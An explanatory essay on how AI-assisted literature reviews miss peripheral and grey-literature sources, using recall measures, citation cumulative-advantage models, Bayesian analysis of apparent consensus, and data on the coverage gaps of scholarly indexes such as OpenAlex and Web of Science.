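# What AI-assisted literature reviews miss: peripheral sources, apparent consensus and the appearance of thoroughness

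## What a literature review covers and how AI tools build one

A literature review collects, weighs and summarizes what others have written on a question, with references so that readers can go back to the originals. People long assembled reviews by hand, from databases, reference lists and colleagues' tips. AI tools now do much of that work. Some only suggest papers, while others, usually called deep research tools, run many searches by themselves and write a cited report. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, describes a closed loop that starts with a complex question and ends with a structured text with citations.

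A reader of such a report can't see what the search missed, even if it missed every working paper on the question or everything in Japanese. Forty references under sensible headings look much the same whether the relevant literature contains fifty documents or five hundred.

*PARIS* (2026) presents an AI system for running whole reviews. One run reviewed the literature on AI methods for reviewing and took in 123 papers. None dealt with deduplication (the removal of duplicate records) or with registering a review's protocol. The authors already knew that tools for automated deduplication existed, so they attributed the absence to the run's queries. A newcomer to the field would probably have mistaken it for a gap in the research.

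### What the kinds of review promise

A narrative review is the loosest kind, with no set rules for how to search. An author who knows the field picks the works that matter and explains how they fit together. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, observe that such reviews rely heavily on what the author already knows and do not normally offer an exhaustive summary. *A guide to evaluating systematic reviews for the busy clinicians* (2023) warns that readers cannot tell whether all the relevant evidence is there unless the author is fully open about the method.

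A systematic review is meant to be far more thorough than other kinds of review. Researchers write a protocol before they start, set criteria for which studies to include, try to find every study that meets them and assess what they find. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care, tells its authors to search as extensively as possible. Systematic reviews also print their database searches line by line so that others can repeat them and judge whether they were adequate, though even an adequate search can miss studies. *Benchmarking veterinary librarians' participation in systematic reviews and scoping reviews* (2019) recommends printing searches this way in looser kinds of review too.

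Scoping reviews also follow a protocol and often search exhaustively, but they aim to map what evidence exists and generally don't assess its quality. Specialists make much finer distinctions. *Conceptual and practical classification of research reviews and other evidence synthesis products* (2018) describes one typology with 14 kinds of review and another with 25 methods of synthesis.

Most AI-written reports offer only what a narrative review offers, though they can look like systematic reviews. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, describes tools that display how many rounds of searching they ran, which queries they used and how many papers each step added. The display imitates PRISMA, the reporting standard for systematic reviews, without the full disclosure that a systematic review needs. It is still useful, but a figure such as "1,200 papers screened"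 counts the papers the search found and doesn't show how many it missed.

### Recall, precision and the list to score against

Suppose 100 relevant documents exist and a tool returns 50 documents, 40 of them relevant. Its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 40/50, or 80%. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is 40/100, or 40%.

Medical searchers call recall "sensitivity". JBI's *Search sensitivity and specificity*, part of a manual for review authors, describes searching as an attempt to balance the two measures. If the search in the example is widened until it returns 500 documents, 90 of them relevant, recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 18%, and someone has to read past 410 irrelevant documents. Systematic reviewers accept much of that work. Makers of commercial AI tools tend to choose high precision and "reasonable recall",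 as Tay puts it in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, because they want to give researchers a useful working set quickly.

A reader can check precision from the report alone by opening the 50 documents and judging whether each is relevant. Recall also depends on the 60 relevant documents that are not on the list. To count them, the reader would have to run a second, better search, whose recall would also be unknown.

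*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a classic legal study in which Blair and Maron observed lawyers and paralegals searching a document collection for 51 information requests. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. Roughly 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, so their results looked successful. Blair and Maron could detect the shortfall only because they ran much broader searches of their own and sampled the results. According to *Case law retrieval* (2022), they suspected that differences in wording between the texts caused the shortfall.

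Measuring recall therefore requires a reference set, a list of relevant documents to score the search against. This can be the studies included in a finished review, the bibliography of a published paper, or the pooled results of several searches, though all of these omit some relevant documents.

Computer science researchers usually judge literature searches against human-written bibliographies. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) tested that standard by having a language model grade the topical relevance of the bibliographies of 250 papers. It rated only 51% of the references moderately relevant or better, compared with 86–88% for the best automated rankings cut to the same length. The human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct co-author. However, the grading came from a single model that was given only each candidate's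 title and abstract, and people have good reasons to cite off-topic works, such as giving credit for software. The result therefore casts doubt on human bibliographies as a standard, but doesn't show that the machine lists are better.

Measuring recall against a pooled set can be circular. *AstroGenesis* (2026), on a search system for astrophysics, reports 92% recall within a pool of candidates, but cautions that the list of relevant papers came partly from the same pool. Open-ended topic searches may have no full list of relevant papers. In *AstaBench*, the Allen Institute for AI's set of tests for research agents, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) estimated how many relevant papers exist by running several lenient versions of their own search tool, combining the results and multiplying the total by a factor between 2 and 10. This method is sensible for ranking tools against each other,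 but it gives only a very rough estimate of how much a tool misses.

A recall figure measures how much of a particular list of references a tool found. Sahu and colleagues counted only references held on arXiv, the preprint server, so missing a government report would not lower a tool's score in their test.

### From question to cited report

To review whether free school meals raise attendance, the tool's language model first turns the question into queries, which might include "school feeding programme attendance" and "free lunch absenteeism". *Deep Research* distinguishes systems that split a question into independent sub-questions, systems that take sub-questions in order, each depending on the last answer, and systems that explore a branching tree. The wording of the queries matters a lot because every later step works on the sources they retrieve.

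The tool then sends the queries to one or more indexes, the databases of records it can search. Keyword search matches words, usually giving rare words more weight. Semantic search turns the query and every document into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another, and returns the nearest documents. It can connect "absenteeism" with "truancy". A traditional search with AND and OR produces a definite set of results that a user can count. Semantic search instead ranks documents by closeness and returns a limited number from the top, a shift that Tay calls the vanishing hit count in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search*.

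Many tools next follow citations backwards, through the reference lists of the papers already found, and forwards, to later papers that cite them. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a survey-writing system that uses both directions to find related papers that a text search alone misses. In the experiment by Sahu and colleagues, plain database queries never recovered more than about 15% of the papers' own references, while versions that followed reference lists recovered more than 80%. Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the test set was built from cited papers, which suits a search that follows citations. Following citations also misses reports that nobody has cited and gives more exposure to work that already has citations, an instance of cumulative advantage.

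By now the pool may hold thousands of candidates, so the tool ranks them and cuts the list. Reaching the 80% in that experiment required keeping 10,000 candidates per paper. The best ranking method had 52% of the references in its top 1,000, 22% in its top 100 and just under 10% in its top 20. Each paper had about 37 references to find, so the top 20 could not have held them all, but most of the 20 were papers that were not among the references.

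Screening comes next, though some tools merge it with ranking. A language model compares each candidate with the question and keeps or rejects it, often on the title and abstract alone. *ScholarGym* (2026), a test environment for this stage, also has a mode in which the model can request the full text before deciding. Access to the full text matters when a document's useful finding is in an appendix. Bragg and colleagues note that the title and abstract are not enough to judge relevance for many of the queries in their own test.

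Finally, the tool reads the remaining documents, in full or in extracts, writes the review and chooses which of them to cite. Many systems search several times, using what they have read to write new queries.

### Six points at which a source can drop out

1. Not indexed. The database has no record of the document, so no query can find it. Semantic Scholar, a free index behind several academic tools, has holes in its stock of monographs and textbooks, according to Tay.

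2. Not accessible. A record exists, but the text sits behind a paywall or a dead link. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one run that gathered 8,729 records, of which only 3,979 came with an abstract, and in which 41 attempts to open a page failed. The tool had little but titles to go on for the rest. This may get worse, since publishers have a growing commercial reason to close off abstracts and full text, as Tay points out.

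3. Not retrieved. The document is in the index and the queries miss it. *ScholarQuest* (2026) tested three search agents, programs in which a language model chooses each next action, on 1,111 queries. For 20 of them no agent found a single target paper, although the agents went through between 408 and 895 candidates on average.

4. Screened out. The document turns up and the tool passes over it. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that inspire new research, a simple retriever placed 70% of the target papers in its top 100. Two agents kept only 57% and 48% of those in their own rankings, and found almost none of the remaining 30%.

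5. Not cited. The tool opens the document and leaves it out of the report, perhaps because another source makes the same point, perhaps for no reason anyone can reconstruct.

6. Cited but misread. The title is in the reference list, but the report misstates what the document found. In 2025 Tay put the share of cited claims that their sources really support at around 80% for the best deep research tools.

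Reducing losses at one of these points can move them to the next. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions, each with one target paper to identify, and logged every step. When they told the agent to use the whole question as its search query, it failed on 333 questions without the target ever appearing in its results. Short keyword queries cut that number to 64. But the number of questions the agent got wrong because the target appeared and it never opened it rose from 67 to 277. Overall accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%.

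Position in the list explains at most part of this. Even when the target first appeared among the top five results, the agent made no attempt to read it in 83 of 175 cases. Li and Zhao then added a rule that forced the agent to look inside a candidate before searching again. With the rule, the agent made 27% more attempts to read and reached the target on 199 questions instead of 191, but its score did not change. These proportions will not carry over to ordinary reviews, because the task was to name one paper rather than survey a field, and Li and Zhao had put the targets in the full-text collection. The distinction between papers the agent was never shown and papers it was shown but ignored should still apply.

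### Peripheral sources and grey literature

Some documents can be missed at several of these points. For example, the best evidence on school meals in one Brazilian state might be a 1994 evaluation by its education department that survives as a scanned PDF, with no record in the main indexes, no abstract to screen and no citations in journal articles. It would also be in Portuguese and use the term *merenda escolar* for school meals.

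A peripheral source is a relevant document that is hard to find through the usual search and citation channels. It can be peripheral because of its format (a blog post, a thesis, a slide deck), language or age, or because it is behind a paywall or in an obscure venue. Vocabulary is easier to overlook, but even an English-language article in a well-indexed journal can be peripheral if its terms differ from the searcher's. Tay collected failed searches from disappointed users of Undermind, an academic deep research tool, and found that they clustered around broad questions that crossed disciplines, where neighbouring fields had no shared terms.

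The largest named group of peripheral sources is grey literature, which is material issued outside commercial and journal publishing, such as working papers, theses, regulatory files and agency reports. Grey and peripheral sources only partly overlap, because a famous working paper is easy to find and a forgotten journal article from 1960 is peripheral but not grey.

A peripheral source is one with low visibility, whatever its quality. Many such sources have little value, but others hold evidence that exists nowhere else. For example, *search strategy development*, a guide to research on search methods, describes a review of the health benefits of environmental conservation work in which Cooper and colleagues found that extensive database searching added little, while grey literature supplied studies that made unique contributions.

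### Missing sources are not invented ones

Public worry about AI and references has mostly been about tools citing papers that do not exist, which is nearly the opposite of leaving out a real source. Readers can catch an invented reference by looking it up, and software can largely prevent it. In one method Tay explains, the database attaches an identifier to each passage it supplies, the model writes only the identifier, and ordinary code replaces it with the full citation. An identifier that matches nothing triggers an alert.

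Fake citations and missed papers need to be counted separately. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven deep research agents search for the older primary papers on how a heart protein binds calcium, with five runs each. It checked whether each citation was real and, separately, which papers on an expert-made list the agents had found. The leading agent missed about half of that list, and checking its citations would not have revealed any of the missing papers.

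## Models of how attention concentrates and repetition resembles agreement

Papers with few citations are harder to find, so they gain fewer new ones. Sociologists, historians and physicists have modelled this loop for more than half a century, mostly to explain why a small number of papers receive so many of the citations. Their models also help predict which sources a search will miss. Simple probability is then enough to work out how badly the sources it does find can mislead a reader.

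### Cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown scientists too little, for joint work and for discoveries that several people made independently. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have receive more.

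Merton also applied the idea to reading. One study he cited estimated that any one chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. In another, 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read depended on who the authors were. Readers short of time use a familiar name as a cue, so he expected the same finding to be more visible when an eminent scientist reported it.

Derek de Solla Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, turned "success breeds success" into mathematics. The best-known form of the rule comes from two physicists, Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*:

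Π(kᵢ) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

Here kᵢ is the number of links that item i has, Σⱼ kⱼ is the total over all items, and Π is the chance that the next link goes to item i. For papers, the links are citations. If three papers have 60, 30 and 10 citations, their chances of getting the next one are 60%, 30% and 10%. Network researchers call this preferential attachment.

If papers gained citations strictly in proportion to those they already had, an uncited paper would never be cited. Price avoided this by counting publication as the first citation. *The shortest path to complex networks* traces the idea of proportional growth back to Yule in 1925 and Simon in 1955, and gives a general version that adds a constant to every count.

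Barabási and Albert simulated a network that grew under their rule. Most items ended with few links and a handful with very many, and the share of items with k links fell roughly as 1/k³. When new items linked at random instead, the very large counts disappeared. An item's expected count grows as the square root of t/tᵢ, where t is the current step and tᵢ is the step at which the item arrived. Age alone therefore gives a paper that arrived at step 100 three times as many links, on average, as one that arrived at step 900.

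### Two equally good papers

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which represent two equally good papers. Each random draw counts as a citation for the paper of that colour, and the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour.

Each paper has a 1/2 chance of getting the first citation. If red gets it, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so red has a 2/3 chance of getting the second. If red gets that one too, its chance of getting the third is 3/4. One of the two papers gets all of the first three citations half the time (2 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4).

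If red does, the urn then holds four red balls and one blue. Red's expected share of all later citations is 80%, and blue has only a 1 in 16 chance of having more citations than red in the long run.

At the start, every possible split of the first 99 citations between the two papers is equally likely, from 99–0 to 0–99, so there is a 50% chance that one paper will receive at least three times as many as the other. If a fair coin decided each citation, that chance would be less than one in a million.

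Statisticians call this a Pólya urn. Price thought it slightly wrong for citations, because a paper's failure to be cited should not make further failure more likely. In his simplest version, each paper has its own urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each red draw counts as a citation and adds another red ball, and drawing stops at the first black ball. Of 1,000 identical papers, about 500 would end with no citations and about ten would reach 99 or more.

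This kind of luck also affects real papers. For years the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sent more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly email listing its new working papers in effectively random order. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found that the paper at the top received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. They found no clear further decline in citations below the top position.

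Nobody can rerun the history of economics to see whether other papers would have become prominent, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 participants. Some chose without seeing other people's choices. The experiment divided the rest into eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

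Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently, and a given song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Listing the songs in order of downloads, rather than in a randomly ordered grid, increased both the inequality and the unpredictability. Quality, as judged by the independent choices, still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real. Sampling a song is much easier than assessing a paper, so the size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to research.

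### What the rule leaves out

The urn gives every paper the same merit and lets it collect citations forever. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, dropped both assumptions. In their model a paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to three things multiplied together: its citations so far, its "fitness" (how strongly the research community responds to it), and an ageing term that eventually fades. The model predicts a paper's lifetime citations as

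c∞ = m(e^λ − 1)

where λ is the paper's fitness relative to others and m is a constant that they set at 30. A paper with λ = 1 ends with about 52 citations and one with λ = 2 with about 192, so doubling the fitness nearly quadruples the total.

To test this, Wang and colleagues followed papers of similar fitness from three journals of very different prestige. In the first few years, the papers in *Cell* had the most citations and those in *Physical Review B* had the fewest, but by year 20 their totals had converged. This is good evidence that a head start from a famous journal can wear off, but weaker evidence that merit determines citations in the long run. The model infers fitness from the citations themselves, so a paper that did well through luck would also get a high fitness score. The model also cannot account for late revivals, such as the surge of citations to Erdős and Rényi's work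 on random graphs four decades after publication.

Price also had doubts about slow accumulation. He estimated that a paper needs about 14 citations before it starts to receive one a year. He wrote of Lowry, the most cited paper of the time, that "it would take far too long for Lowry to become Lowry". He suggested that peers judge a paper soon after it appears, and that the resulting first pulse of citations usually determines its later history.

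An author's prestige may matter more than a paper's own citation count. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, measured how unequally citations are distributed among preprints, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one paper has everything), and got 0.88. Preferential attachment would have had to be considerably stronger than it was to produce that much inequality alone. The preprint authors' standing in traditional journals played a substantial role. This is closer to Merton's account, in which advantage builds up around names, than to the urn model. But cumulative advantage can't explain differences in productivity among the youngest scientists, who have had little time to accumulate any (*Top performers and top journals*, 2026).

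A paper's venue can also reduce its citations. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) reports that papers in a now-defunct journal received 20% fewer citations than comparable papers in active journals.

The most relevant question for AI tools is whether citations concentrate because of how people choose papers or because of which papers they are shown. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a citation network in which language models acted as authors. Recommending papers at random reduced the concentration of citations more than hiding citation information from the models did. If real tools behave similarly, hiding citation counts will do little to reduce concentration while the retrieval step keeps returning the same well-known papers.

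### Modest losses multiply

A source must pass every stage of a search to reach the final review. The figures below are invented, and each is the chance that a source passes a stage if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Peripheral source | Central source |
|---|---|---|
| The index contains it | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The search retrieves it | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Screening keeps it | 0.70 | 0.95 |
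| The review cites it | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The central source is less than twice as likely as the peripheral one to survive any single stage, but overall it is about 4.5 times as likely to appear. Fixing one stage would only partly close this gap. If retrieval worked as well for the peripheral source as for the central one, the peripheral source's overall chance of appearing would rise from 17% to 25%. This assumes that the later stages wouldn't then lose more, but in Li and Zhao's experiment they did.

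The same arithmetic explains how a review can miss a whole group of sources. Suppose five peripheral reports bear on a question. If they are included or missed independently of one another, the chance that all five are absent is 0.83⁵, or about 40%. But reports in the same language or from the same agency tend to be missed together. If the index and the search either catch all five or miss all five, the chance of losing the whole group in these first two stages is 52%, and the later stages raise the total to about 58%.

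The sources each review cites then gain a citation, which makes them easier for the next review to find than the sources it missed.

### Five reports or one

Apparent consensus is agreement among the sources shown that overstates the independent support for a claim. Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the overstatement:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

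Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a claim is true, and each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3 five times, giving 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%.

If instead one group did the work and the other four reports repeat it, the repeats would follow the first report whether or not the claim is true. Each repeat multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Most real cases fall between these two extremes. If each repeating group checked the claim just enough to make its report 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the five reports together would give odds of about 6 to 1.

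In a list of references, both cases look like five citations. Steven Greenberg mapped a real network of this kind, built around one claim about a muscle disease. Counting more citing papers doesn't help. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) argues that in citation analysis generally, larger datasets do not solve the problem when citing decisions depend on one another. Salganik and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their music market, where participants who knew more about other people's choices seemed to agree more about which songs were good.

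Merton valued independent rediscovery because it gives a finding more chances of being noticed. He also suggested that a single report by an eminent scientist may become as visible as several independent reports by unknown scientists. By the arithmetic above, the several reports are still stronger evidence.

Missing dissent can do as much damage, even when every supporting report is independent. Suppose a dissenting report is three times as likely if the claim is false, so each one divides the odds that the claim is true by 3, while each supporting report multiplies them by 3. If the odds start even, five reports on each side leave them even. A reader whose search retrieves only the five supporting reports would put the odds at 243 to 1 in the claim's favor.

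A search can cause this even if it suppresses dissent only partly. Suppose ten supporting reports have the central chances from the table and ten dissenting reports have the peripheral ones. On average, the review will cite about eight supporting reports and two dissenting ones. A reader who takes those ten at face value will arrive at odds of 729 to 1, when the full literature gives even odds.

Readers can allow for this if they know how good the search was. Suppose that five dissenting reports would exist if a claim were false, and none if it were true. If those reports were peripheral sources, a review would miss all five about 40% of the time, so finding no dissent is only 2.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If they were central sources, finding no dissent would be about 1,300 times as likely. "No studies contradict this" can therefore be strong evidence or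 almost none, depending on the search's recall, which reviews usually don't report.

### The case for concentration

A reader with time for 20 papers out of 500 needs some way to choose, and starting with the visible ones is sensible if they tend to be better. Merton observed that the benefit can compound, because readers who expect a paper to be important read it more carefully and get more out of it. *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006) argues that the Matthew effect allocates credit fairly.

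In 1966 there were about 26,000 scientific and technical journals, and the Science Citation Index drew on 1,573 of them. If those were the most cited, Price's model implied that about 6% of the journals would cover 72% of all citable papers. He also calculated that doubling a collection of the million most successful items would raise total successes by only 5%, at more than double the cost. These are strong reasons for a librarian to stop buying. But Price measured success by citations or use, so an overlooked report, however good, adds almost nothing to his total by definition.

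In models that give each item a hidden quality separate from its popularity, popularity sometimes helps the best items rise and sometimes holds them back. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) found that choosing popular items helped the best ones rise when the exploration cost was intermediate, but was more likely to hold quality back outside that range. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) assumed that users can pick out the best item only within a random subset. Popularity and quality ended up perfectly aligned if the ranking used popularity wisely and users made a small effort to compare items, but careless use of popularity could seriously hinder good items.

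So the efficiency argument depends on somebody continuing to look at unpopular items and judge them on their merits. Merton described a case where this didn't happen, in which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, then found merit in it once they learned he had written it.

Concentration is a good way to find a few useful papers quickly, but a much worse way to estimate the balance of evidence, since a selection of excellent papers can still favour one side. Reading time is also less scarce for a tool that can read several hundred papers in one run than it was for Merton's chemists.

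### Telling useful filtering from harmful filtering

A lopsided distribution of citations doesn't prove that preferential attachment produced it. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) shows that sufficiently unequal fitness can produce the same kind of distribution without any preferential attachment. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) proves that, in general, records of what people chose are not enough to separate an item's popularity from its quality. To separate them, the ranking system has to sometimes show items that are not yet popular.

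The most informative observations therefore come from cases where visibility changes but quality does not. In the NBER data, papers randomly placed at the top of an email received 27% more citations, which would not happen if citations depended on quality alone. An AI tool could be tested in a similar way, by shuffling the candidate sources or hiding their authors and citation counts, then checking whether the tool still picks the same ones.

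In a blind review, experts can also compare a random sample of the documents that a search missed or discarded with those it kept. If the missed or discarded documents were clearly worse, that would suggest the search is a useful filter. The experts need a standard other than citations, because whether citations track quality is part of the dispute.

Comparing the results of the discarded studies with those of the studies kept can reveal a filter that favours one answer, which even a fair judgement of quality would miss. If both sets point the same way on average, the omissions mostly reduce precision. If the discarded studies lean towards the opposite answer, the review is biased, and adding them back will show by how much. For claims with many citations, it is also worth tracing each citation to its data and counting the separate studies behind them.

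## Counts of what indexes and publishing rules leave out

The table of survival chances above used an invented figure of 80% for a peripheral source's chance of being in the index. Researchers have measured the real figures for several kinds of source, and some are far lower. OpenAlex, a free index that many researchers now use instead of subscription databases, includes only 37% of China's core journals.

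### How the main indexes choose what to hold

Web of Science and Scopus, the two established subscription databases, index a preselected list of publications. Google Scholar crawls the web and indexes anything that looks academic, including paywalled articles that publishers let it access. A nonprofit launched OpenAlex in 2022. It combines data from repositories, from Crossref, where many publishers register their articles, and from Microsoft Academic, a search engine that Microsoft retired in 2021. Semantic Scholar began with computer science, then added biomedicine and later Microsoft Academic's records.

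Google Scholar does not share its database, so nobody can compare it with the others record by record. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2021), in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations’ COCI*, used citations instead. They took 2,515 highly cited English-language documents from 2006, about ten in each of 252 subjects, and in 2019 collected the later documents that each database listed as citing them. If one database listed a citing document and another didn't, the second probably did not hold it. Google Scholar found 88% of the roughly three million citations, and 26% of the total appeared in Google Scholar alone. The share each database found varied a lot by field:

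| Field | Google Scholar | Microsoft Academic | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, literature and arts | 87% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Business, economics and management | 88% | 47% | 34% | 29% |
| Social sciences | 88% | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| Engineering and computer science | 88% | 63% | 61% | 48% |
| Health and medical sciences | 85% | 63% | 59% | 51% |
| Chemical and material sciences | 90% | 69% | 75% | 72% |

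So a search confined to Web of Science could reach almost three quarters of this literature in chemistry but only a quarter in the humanities. The Microsoft column is a rough guide to the coverage of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which inherited Microsoft's records, though both have grown since 2019. The method can miss peripheral sources because it only detects documents that cite something famous. It also slightly overstates Google Scholar's coverage by counting duplicate records as extra finds.

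According to a summary on the website of the business school INSEAD, an earlier version of the study examined the citations that only Google Scholar had found. Between 48% and 65% of these came from outside journals, mostly from theses, books, conference papers and unpublished material, and 19% to 38% were not in English.

A more recent test, *Comparing Conventional and Alternative Mechanisms of Discovering and Accessing the Scientific Literature* (2025), looked up 875 known documents in 15 services. Google Scholar, OpenAlex and one university's library search had the most complete records. This is encouraging for OpenAlex, but the test covered only documents that somebody already had a reference for.

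AI tools can make only limited use of Google Scholar's breadth because the site shows at most 1,000 results per query and has no interface for programs. Martín-Martín and colleagues therefore had to write their own scraper and solve the site's CAPTCHAs by hand. OpenAlex is much easier to build software on because anyone can download its data in bulk.

Selection rules also create gaps in coverage of earlier years. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) identified 219 highly cited documents from 2006 that were missing from Web of Science, Scopus or both. In the humanities, Web of Science lacked 28% of the highly cited documents and Scopus lacked 17%. The most common reason, which accounted for 56% of the documents missing from Web of Science, was that the database started covering the journal or conference only after 2006. A user who sees the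 journal in the index today could easily assume that its older issues are there too.

### Titles, abstracts and full text

An index may include a document but very little of its text. Most searches in Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex match words in titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar indexes the full text. Suppose an agency's report on rural roads includes one table on school attendance before and after a canteen opened. A full-text search for "school canteen attendance" could find the report, but an abstract search would not. Full-text searches are less precise, however, because they also return documents that only mention canteens in passing.

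Searches of abstracts also miss papers whose abstracts aren't in the index. Borrego and Urbano (2025) report that 107 million of the 271 million standard records in *OpenAlex*, or 40%, have no abstract. Often the publisher is responsible. Borrego and Urbano cite a study of 2023 and 2024 which found that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society had deposited no abstracts with Crossref. An article from one of the world's largest publishers can therefore be searchable only by its title, even when the index has the whole abstract of an open-access article in a small journal.

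Missing abstracts can affect semantic search more than keyword search, which can still find some works by their titles. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) compares documents by their embeddings, which its method can compute only for works with an English abstract. The system therefore left out the 45.5% of works in the May 2024 version of OpenAlex that had no English abstract.

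Reference lists have gaps too, which weakens searches that follow citations. Borrego and Urbano found no references for 64% of OpenAlex's standard records, although some of these are editorials and other items that may never have had any. When a paper cites something that OpenAlex doesn't hold, OpenAlex drops the reference, whereas Web of Science and Scopus keep it as a secondary entry. In one example, OpenAlex showed only five of an article's nine references. Three of the four missing ones were to US Department of Education publications, so a tool following the article's references in OpenAlex could not have reached them.

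### Work in other languages

Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) that English accounts for 96.4% of the articles in Web of Science. OpenAlex's English share is 75% according to its own language labels, but the team checked several thousand articles by hand and revised that to about 68%. Earlier studies found that Scopus is also almost entirely English. Google Scholar's overall English share is unknown because outsiders can't draw a random sample from it.

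The difference between 75% and 68% comes from labelling errors. OpenAlex used software that guessed the language from the abstract, or from the title if there was no abstract, and many Chinese and Russian journals print both in English. About 14.7% of the labels were wrong. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that the index labelled 5.5 million Chinese articles and 4 million Russian ones as English. Anyone filtering for Chinese would miss those 5.5 million articles, though an English query might still find them through their translated abstracts. The errors therefore do the most harm to people looking for foreign-language work.

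Papers indexed in both Web of Science and OpenAlex are even more heavily English than those in either database alone. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, matched 6.6 million records from 2021 to 2023 across the two databases, and 99.3% of the articles and reviews among them were in English. Web of Science labelled 3,915 of these articles and reviews as Chinese, while OpenAlex labelled only 394 that way. A tool that kept only papers found in both databases as a precaution would discard nearly everything in other languages.

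China is the best-documented case. Its Chinese-language science journals published about 997,300 citable articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals that the Science Citation Index covers. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, compared OpenAlex with Wanfang, a Chinese database, across a standard list of 1,987 core journals. OpenAlex held 734 of the journals and 24% of the articles in those 734. If the missing journals publish about as much as the others, OpenAlex has roughly 9% of the articles in China's core journals.

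The gaps varied by field. OpenAlex held 70% of the core journals in biology and 64% in medicine, but 15% in politics and law and 8% in literature. It had reference lists for only 7% of the Chinese articles it held. Some of the apparent gap is due to faulty records, since Zhang and colleagues found another 192,108 articles that were in OpenAlex without a usable link to their journal. In the study's data, 92% of these Chinese articles were labelled as English, but OpenAlex has since improved its language labels.

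Coverage also changes abruptly over time. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* that about 60–70% of the Chinese papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 came from CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database, but that the share was close to zero by 2016. A chart of China's output drawn from OpenAlex therefore peaks in 2011, level with the United States, and then falls steeply, while Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth. A tool that relies on OpenAlex finds little of what Chinese scientists have published since 2016 outside international journals.

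Publishing rules explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's agencies for registering DOIs, the permanent identifiers of articles, have no fields for abstracts or references in their records and offer no open bulk access. By contrast, OpenAlex labelled Spanish and Portuguese articles correctly more than 90% of the time, which Céspedes and colleagues attribute to Latin America's strong open repositories. A Brazilian journal article on *merenda escolar* is probably easier to find than a Chinese article on the same subject, even though neither is in English.

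### Working papers and agency reports

Agency reports are usually free online, but that doesn't guarantee them readers. In a 2014 World Bank working paper, *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, Doemeland and Trevino counted downloads and citations of the Bank's policy reports between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,611 reports, 517 had no downloads and only 25 had more than 1,000. Almost 87% had no citations. Expensive reports on populous middle-income countries did better, so evidence about small, poor countries was probably among the least read.

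Doemeland and Trevino note that about 49% of these reports had the stated aim of informing public debate or influencing the development community, and for those a download count is a reasonable test. Low counts matter less for reports meant as consultancy. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* cautions that many of the reports addressed narrow technical questions or helped to design loans. The World Bank made the same point on its blog, citing a survey in which most government officials who had received such reports thought they achieved their objectives.

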